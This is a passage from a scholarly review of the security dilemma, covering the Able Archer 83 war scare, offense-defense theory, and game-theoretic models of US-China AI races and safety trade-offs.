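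|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 12 | 6% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 6% | 20% |

Making errors fifty times rarer cuts the time two security seekers spend in conflict by less than half. The tragic share levels off at about a fifth, whereas in Kydd's one-shot model it would fall towards zero. Conflict between security seekers disappears only if mistrust falls along with the error rate.

The strength of this reply depends on how much governments remember. It is extreme to assume that states with archives and professional diplomats remember only one round. But records help only if both sides accept the same account of what happened, and rivals often date the start of a conflict differently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who observed that everyone claims to be responding appropriately to someone else's violence.

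The historical example is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a civil war in 1851 and several more by 1902. Four calmer decades followed before violence returned in the 1940s. Hard-liners arranged the parties' 1957 agreement to share power, which suggests that peace did not depend on either side softening its aims. This stopping and starting fits the model well, but the cause fits less neatly, because the Conservatives feared that a growing Liberal party would soon shut them out of power for good. They could have feared this real shift in strength without misreading anything the Liberals had done.

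### Able Archer 83

The most famous possible example of a dangerous misreading is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO ran the exercise every year and was not planning an attack. But relations with the Soviet Union were unusually bad that autumn. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were due to arrive in Western Europe.

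The claim that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram from Moscow, sent on 8 or 9 November, that reported an alert at American bases. He concluded from it that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun.

Other evidence supports at least part of his account. Just after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for aggression (National Security Archive, 2018). His public warning may have been propaganda, but the Soviet General Staff made the same complaint in a confidential analysis in February 1984 (National Security Archive, 2025). A US presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990, after more than 75 interviews, and had little doubt that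 the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets.

The board took up the case because of Leonard Perroots, who was a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise. He wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army had gone on alert, including preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, reported from the released records that fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood ready, loaded with nuclear bombs.

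In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles rejects the claim that NATO's Able Archer exercise nearly led to war in 1983. Drawing on archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, he found that East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and told their leaders that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet officers were monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. The Soviet-led alliance also ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which it would hardly have done if it had feared that the exercise was cover for an attack.

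Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, also disputes the story of the loaded aircraft. Perroots's analysts thought some of the planes carried radar-jamming equipment, which does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. And if Moscow had expected war, it would have made little sense to alert only a few air units.

Miles has the better case about the top leadership, since nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that the leaders considered striking first. The evidence is less clear about lower-ranking commanders. The KGB's archives remain closed to most scholars, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. A CIA report in the National Security Archive's collection concludes that the agency did not know how much of the "war scare" was real fear and how much parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used for their own ends.

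Even in the alarming version, the Soviet alert did not set off a spiral. When Perroots told his commander about the unusual Soviet activity, the commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots said the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise and advised him to watch and wait. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, he recognized that the rival might be responding to his own side's action, and this recognition lets a state excuse a hostile response. If he had taken the alert for an unprovoked threat, the Americans might have responded with an alert of their own.

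Leaders in Washington found the Soviet reaction harder to interpret. On 18 November Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid to influence American policy. The advisory board criticized US intelligence agencies for assuming that Soviet leaders would believe in America's peaceful intentions because Americans did, a mistake Butterfield had described three decades earlier.

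The Korean airliner is a clearer case of a misreading that led to violence. Soviet forces shot it down after it strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. A KGB chief told his East German counterpart that Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was on a reconnaissance mission, and would not have shot it down if they had known it was a passenger plane. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the Politburo's later conduct fits his account. According to Miles, it decided on 24 November that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border.

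## Why compute and AI safety work can look like threats

Soviet officers could in principle have identified the Korean airliner, because a passenger plane and a spy plane are different aircraft. A data centre's purpose is harder to identify, because the same building can help design medicines one month and weapons the next. A rival that sees the building clearly may still not know what it is for.

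Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on the offence-defence balance and on distinguishability, which is how well an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. When defence has the advantage, a state that adds to its forces increases its own security more than it reduces its rival's, so both can be safe. When attack has the advantage, protection by purely defensive means becomes very expensive, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first. Forts are an example of distinguishably defensive forces, because they can stop an invading army but cannot occupy territory, whereas mobile heavy guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

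| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may strike first. | The security dilemma exists, but states with modest needs can often be safe together. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may be easy. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

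Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right-hand box, because attacking was usually harder than defending but the armies that supported a defence could also support an attack. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left-hand box, largely because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage.

His example of a doubly stable world was one in which both superpowers relied on submarine-launched nuclear missiles. These missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but could not find the other side's submarines, so neither side had to respond when the other built more. Peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate. Equipment for hunting submarines would therefore threaten it even if a state wanted only to protect its own cities, because a state that was safe from retaliation could also attack.

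### What a rival can infer

Even if B correctly identifies A's weapons as offensive, it does not know why A bought them. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser gives four reasons why a security-seeking state might buy such weapons. The state may have no better option because attack is so much easier than defence. It may have promised to protect an ally, or it may need to retake land lost early in a war. It may also want to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack.

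Jervis wrote that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell a rival's motives from its forces. Glaser calls this logically flawed, since a step that peaceful and greedy states would both take should not change a rival's level of mistrust. Forces that don't reveal motives therefore make a rational rival's existing suspicion hard to remove, because a peaceful state cannot prove its intentions by what it builds, but they don't create that suspicion.

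Clear differences between attack and defence may not be enough to reveal a state's motives either. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, all states have a reason to adopt defensive forces, so a state must make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. In his view, states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. If he is right, aggressors are harder to identify than Jervis's "doubly stable" case suggests.

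*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* reports that critics doubt offense-defense theory is useful at all, mainly because the balance between offense and defense is hard to measure. For example, German tanks led the breakthrough into France in 1940, but a concentrated French tank reserve might have cut it off. Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Glaser cites work by the political scientist James Fearon, who found that the frequency of war over long historical periods runs counter to the theory's standard predictions.

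Leaders also misjudge the balance between offense and defense. Jervis thought European governments would have been in the doubly stable world before 1914 if they had understood their own technology. Ignorance can also keep leaders calm, as in the 1950s, when the superpowers' bombers and missiles were vulnerable to a first strike. Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had realized this.

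Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage rather than a very large one. They must then spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that do break out are long and destructive. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

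Jervis wrote about weapons, but most AI is not a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply distinguishability to technology with both civilian and military uses. They ask whether the military version differs from the civilian one in appearance, development or deployment, and how quickly its owners could convert one into the other.

Vaynman and Volpe add a second variable, integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, and if integration is also high, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than states are willing to show.

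Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They coded 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biological weapons since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Among these cases, states reached an agreement only on biological weapons, and that agreement has no verification system. Some of the coding seems generous. For example, they count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although states may never have wanted one.

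Long-range rockets offer better evidence, because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more even nuclear balance also helped, but American intelligence reports from the time describe the two kinds of rocket as easier to distinguish.

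Civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart from weapons. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that.

AI chips are not in the data set because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They later placed AI in the dead zone in a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They argue that nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, whereas AI inspectors might see algorithms, training data and how a government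 uses them. They also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialized factories. This may be true of software, but not of leading chips. Compute should therefore be easier to count than models, even if the count does not show what anyone is using it for.

### Five AI measures as a rival might see them

Each measure in this table has an ordinary civilian or safety purpose, but also a hostile use that a rival could not rule out based on what it can normally see.

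| Measure | What a rival can observe | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Training cluster:** thousands of linked chips that train AI models | Buildings, power lines, some chip purchases | Work on weapons, cyberattacks or war planning |
| **Cyber-defence model:** an AI that finds software flaws so that owners can repair them | Announcements and published repairs | Unpublished flaws kept for attacks |
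| **Closed safety evaluation:** secret tests of what harm a model could do | That tests took place, perhaps a summary | Use of the results to choose or improve a weapon |
| **Compute registry:** a record of who owns advanced chips and where they are | The reporting rules | Use of the record to cut off buyers or pick targets for sabotage |
| **Secured model weights:** strong protection for the numbers that make up a trained model | Tighter security at the developer | Secret military use of the model |

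Jervis noted that new transport links alarm a rival more when they have no commercial value, because only an army would want them. Training clusters have great commercial value, which makes any one of them less alarming but also makes a military project easy to disguise as a civilian one. The size of a cluster is also weak evidence of its purpose. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, reasoned that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so Germany could not want more arms for defence. Similar reasoning doesn't work for compute, because there is no level at which a country clearly has all it could use for peaceful purposes.

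The peaceful and hostile uses of a cyber-defence model both begin with finding a flaw. They diverge only when the owner decides whether to disclose it. A rival can count the disclosed flaws but cannot know how many others the owner has found.

Securing model weights is the closest equivalent to building a fort. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, points out that most measures to protect a country's AI from attack give it little extra power to threaten anyone. But he warns that a state cannot maximize both its own protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. If state A is cautious partly because state B could steal or sabotage its models, better security removes that reason for caution, much as equipment for hunting submarines would have done.

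### When a safety measure also denies capability

Suppose A's developers build a model that can find serious flaws in almost any software. If they released it to everyone, criminals would use it, so A shares it only with its own agencies and close allies, who repair their systems. B runs much of the same software, and its systems stay open to attack unless A passes on the repairs. A restricted the model for safety, but B is in the same position as if A had been seeking an advantage.

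B may escalate in response even if it trusts A as much as before. In the earlier stag hunt, B could hold back as long as its mistrust was no higher than 33%. Suppose B's mistrust stays at 25%, because peaceful and greedy governments would both restrict such a model. But B now has more to lose by holding back if A turns out to be greedy. If that loss rises from 1 to 2, the limit drops to 20%, and B escalates.

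A could undo part of the harm by giving B the software repairs without the model that found the flaws. It is harder to share only the helpful part in biology, where much of the knowledge that helps people develop treatments could also help them make a pathogen more dangerous.

Vaynman and Volpe's remedy for the dead zone has a similar side effect. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize, for example by requiring digital watermarks or special hardware. Members would impose stricter conditions on outsiders and make access to military AI or security guarantees depend on compliance. If the United States and China both joined, each might understand the other's forces better, but if one stayed outside, it would face a group of rivals that coordinated their military standards and withheld technology from it.

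### Who owns the technology

Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips worries Washington less than China's progress does, so the technology alone cannot explain Washington's fear. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that how easily others can distinguish civilian from military technology also depends on how a country organizes its economy. Foreign governments find it harder to believe that a technology will stay civilian if the state can direct private firms, or if civilian and military industries work closely together.

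Kot tested this on a single case, American export controls on China. He used process tracing, which follows a sequence of events and decisions to see whether the proposed cause was at work. He drew on policy documents, histories and the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organizations subject to tight export restrictions. He predicted that controls would become stricter as it became harder to tell Chinese firms, the state and the army apart.

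In the 1990s China gave the managers of many state enterprises more independence and made more room for private business. American officials came to believe they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under rules introduced in 1996, American companies needed no licence to sell Chinese civilian users a computer three and a half times as powerful as the limit for military users. In 2020, about 98% of the $22.6 billion in US exports to China involving controlled dual-use technology still went without a licence.

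Xi Jinping, China's leader, made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy, which encouraged private firms to supply the armed forces. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations on the US Entity List for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. Such organizations made up about two-thirds of the Chinese additions in that period. In October 2022 the United States restricted advanced chips for China as a whole, rather than only for individual buyers.

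The figures in the thesis also show why sorting the buyers was difficult. According to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, examined the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and found that about 61% of the known suppliers were private technology companies.

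The sequence fits Kot's argument but doesn't establish the cause. He uses the strictness of export controls as his measure of how threatened the United States felt, so he cannot show separately that blurred boundaries caused the fear and that the fear caused the controls. Worsening relations could have led American officials both to distrust Chinese firms and to restrict exports.

Kot's own historical account suggests that the wider relationship between the two countries matters a great deal. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It had little reason to worry about civilian technology reaching an army it was helping to strengthen. Kot also cites research finding that public and private institutions are more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. Blurred boundaries therefore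 seem to worsen existing mistrust more than they create it.

### Whether advanced AI favours attack

Experts disagree about which column of Jervis's table AI belongs in. Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage sees the race itself as the danger. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work, and that it will make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

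James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would give a major power either a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear retaliation. Both would be extremely complex, and nobody could test them under real conditions. The other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

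Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten this period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. But a race may make governments and companies more secretive, so a faster race might not have the openness her argument depends on.

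Fearon's case is convincing for nuclear war, but much of the escalation between the United States and China happens far below that level. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws favours defence if owners can repair them before attackers exploit them, and attack if they cannot. The same model can therefore protect members of an exclusive club, who get it first and have time to make repairs, while outsiders may face attackers before they can do the same.

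Governments will act on what they believe about the balance, even if they are wrong. Mueller warns that a state might attack a rival's AI projects because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. He advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but notes that companies seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate it. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two peaceful states could escalate simply because neither could rule out that technology favoured attack. Fearon's argument would remove that danger only if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other had.

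## What formal models of AI races assume about hostility

In the games described so far, a state either escalates or holds back. A country racing to build advanced AI also has to decide how much testing to skip, and an accident in one country could harm all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, and most later models of AI races borrow from it.

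### Trading safety for speed

Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

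In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The model leaves out teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Suppose there are n teams, capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows even its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the cut brings an expected gain of 0.01 × se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting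 when the gain equals the cost:

se = 1/n, or s = 1/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. That chance falls to 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and to zero at 0.5 or below. Five teams with an enmity of 1 face an 80% chance. The danger is lower when skill matters more relative to skipping safety. If capability ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two teams would choose complete safety at any level of enmity.

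Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with capability between 0 and 1:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Almost 0 | 0% | 33% | Almost 0% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it would rarely win otherwise. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

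The bottom row of the middle column is surprising because the teams there hardly mind losing, yet a team with a capability of 0.2 still chooses a safety level of only about 0.2. If it chose complete safety, it would lose even to weaker teams, because they would take more risks. This result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the state with the lower score sometimes wins. In that version, the danger disappears as enmity approaches zero.

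### Enmity can be greed or fear

In these models, "enmity" measures only how much worse a team does if its rival wins safely, which need not involve hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it can be high because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would endanger the loser. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call it equally a measure of how desperate a state is to win. A state that wants to dominate its rival can therefore have the same enmity as one that fears being dominated, and the two behave identically in these models.

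Telling them apart would require seeing whether each would hold back if it were sure the other would. But Armstrong and colleagues' model has no outcome in which both hold back, because somebody always builds the AI.

Fear of losing also depends on what a state expects the winner to do. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Suppose a state would lose nothing if a peaceful rival won, but would find a greedy rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If it sees a 40% chance that its rival is greedy, its enmity is 0.4. Mistrust can therefore produce enmity between two states that are both security seekers. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, as in the first column of the table, both choose complete safety until each sees more than a 50% chance that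 the other is greedy. When each sees a 75% chance, the chance of disaster is 33%.

The American bomb project gives some evidence of both motives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb was one reason they pressed on. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former US nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious. Germany had surrendered before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot have been the reason for going through with it, although the United States was still at war with Japan.

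### Laggards that gamble

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states can wait and learn instead of choosing once. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. At the top level, the technology is safe and certain to work. Below that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and a disaster gives both states −1. If neither state ever wins, each gets a payoff between −e and 0. Both would therefore rather win than remain in a permanent stalemate, though here too the reason could be greed or fear.

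A lagging state waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology is too poor to give it much chance. If enmity is high and its technology is reasonably good, it deploys what it has before it understands the dangers, because waiting would probably mean losing. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the lagging state causes a disaster. If the lagging state catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the danger falls. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one. By contrast, a close race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, where teams cannot make their technology safer by waiting.

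Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states avoid it until they have mastered the technology. In the model, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster if the states settle on the safest equilibrium. If researchers lower the 22% to 16%, both states start deploying the most powerful version at once, and the race's chance of ending in disaster rises to about 17%. Further improvements reduce the danger, because neither state has a riskier option left to switch to. When enmity is high, states may already be using the riskiest version, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

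In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether it helps for states to know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead wins the race. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 73% chance when it is 10. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that racing is hopeless, but two evenly matched states can see that cutting a little more safety could decide the race. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than secret ones when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

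Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival's capability can speed up an arms race. But it is weaker evidence for the model, which is about skipping safety, not how many weapons a state builds.

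### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Other writers leave out safety levels and ask which of the two basic games an AI race resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view. They argue that racing increases the risk that people will lose control of AI or misuse it, or that a rival will start a preventive war. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and point out that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. If these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to less than 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

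Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at almost every intellectual task. They describe the race between the United States and China as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

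In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A lone racer gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be its better choice, compared with 67% in the earlier stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if the means of checking compliance were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be 50% sure.

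They also assume that states care above all about survival. This rules out greedy states, so the argument shows that two security seekers could avoid a race, but not that the United States and China are security seekers. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear alone could still start a race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would be just as bad. It will then build, even though it has no wish to harm China.

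Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the "dead zone", where adequate inspections would reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

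Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more pessimistic result without any hostile states. Two identical countries choose simultaneously whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or faster and with less care. Exactly one of them will get AGI first, and it gains more than the other. Both have the same information, so neither doubts the other's aims. They tend to race when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of speeding up. When the risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding shared existential risks to a race could create the conditions for cooperation.

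In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) derive a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that countries care about relative capability. A country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 0.5, the country would give up 1 unit of its own capability to take away 3 of its rival's. Taken literally, this is hostile intent, because the country would make that trade even if the rival posed no danger. But ψ could also stand for fear of what a stronger rival might do.

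The formula also implies that a country may race even if it doesn't care about relative capability. If its own AI work doesn't affect its rival's capability, the rival's capability subtracts the same amount from its payoff whether or not it races, so it races if doing so raises its own capability by more than the cost. The weight ψ makes each country worse off when the other progresses, which is why both can end up worse off. It directly affects a country's choices once the country can reduce its rival's capability, for example by cutting off the rival's chip supply.

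### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would stop developing superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. Each either races or pauses, which in this model means taking full precautions. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by C, which can be greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

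Take two equally capable states with W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

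In the middle range the game is a stag hunt, so the states may not pause even if a catastrophe would be several times as bad as the prize is good. If W falls to 0.1, both states pause even when C is zero. Like enmity, W combines greed and fear in one number. It includes hostility between the states, but also how far the loser shares in the benefits and how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage.

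A gap in capability can prevent a mutual pause. If C is 2.5 and one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's score, the leader pauses whatever the other state does. The trailing state, which would probably lose a fair race, races in the hope of overtaking the leader. Two equal states could agree to pause at the same C.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit in Britain and the new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that governments put C above the limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the 2025 US AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, which suggests the opposite.

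In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that want only profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced company passes safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

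When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company with a lead would rather wait for safety research to catch up. In between, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. In this middle range, a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the most advanced company and the rival would still be pushing ahead.

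Suppose that safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and that each company's profit grows by 4% a year when both race. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that moving only as fast as safety research is more profitable than racing only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 2% a year. Below that, both companies are better off racing, even if they trust each other completely. The companies count only their own lost profits, so a 2% risk could be far higher than everyone else would accept.

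Companies also find it harder to keep a slow pace if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because one of them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model make only one choice, so they can use the information to decide how much safety to skip but not to respond when a rival speeds up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so openness helps them hold back.

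### What the models contain and leave out

None of these models includes uncertainty about whether a particular rival is greedy, which was central to Kydd's work and to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's.

| Model | Hostile types, a preference for relative power, or neither? | Does it predict racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No hostile types; enmity could be greed or fear | Yes, unless enmity is low or skill matters much more than shortcuts |
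| Stafford and colleagues | No hostile types; enmity could be greed or fear | Yes, if enmity is high enough |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No hostile types; enmity could be greed or fear | Yes, especially if a small lead is decisive |
| Katzke and Futerman | Neither | Only if a state doubts that its rival will hold back |
| Abraham and colleagues | Neither, but being first pays more | Yes, if that advantage outweighs the perceived risks |
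| Catalini and colleagues | A preference for relative power | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | No hostile types; the winner's advantage includes hostility | Yes, if a catastrophe would cost little enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Neither, but a rival's progress cuts profits | Yes at low risk, possibly at medium risk |

The models support the claim that an AI race doesn't need hostile intent, since racing can be rational for states or companies that only want to avoid losing. They are weaker evidence of how common such races are, because each result depends on how bad it is to lose and how bad a disaster would be, and nobody has measured either. A critic could fairly object that in the models with enmity, losing is so bad only because the winner is expected to abuse its power. The objection doesn't apply to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that falls behind only loses customers.

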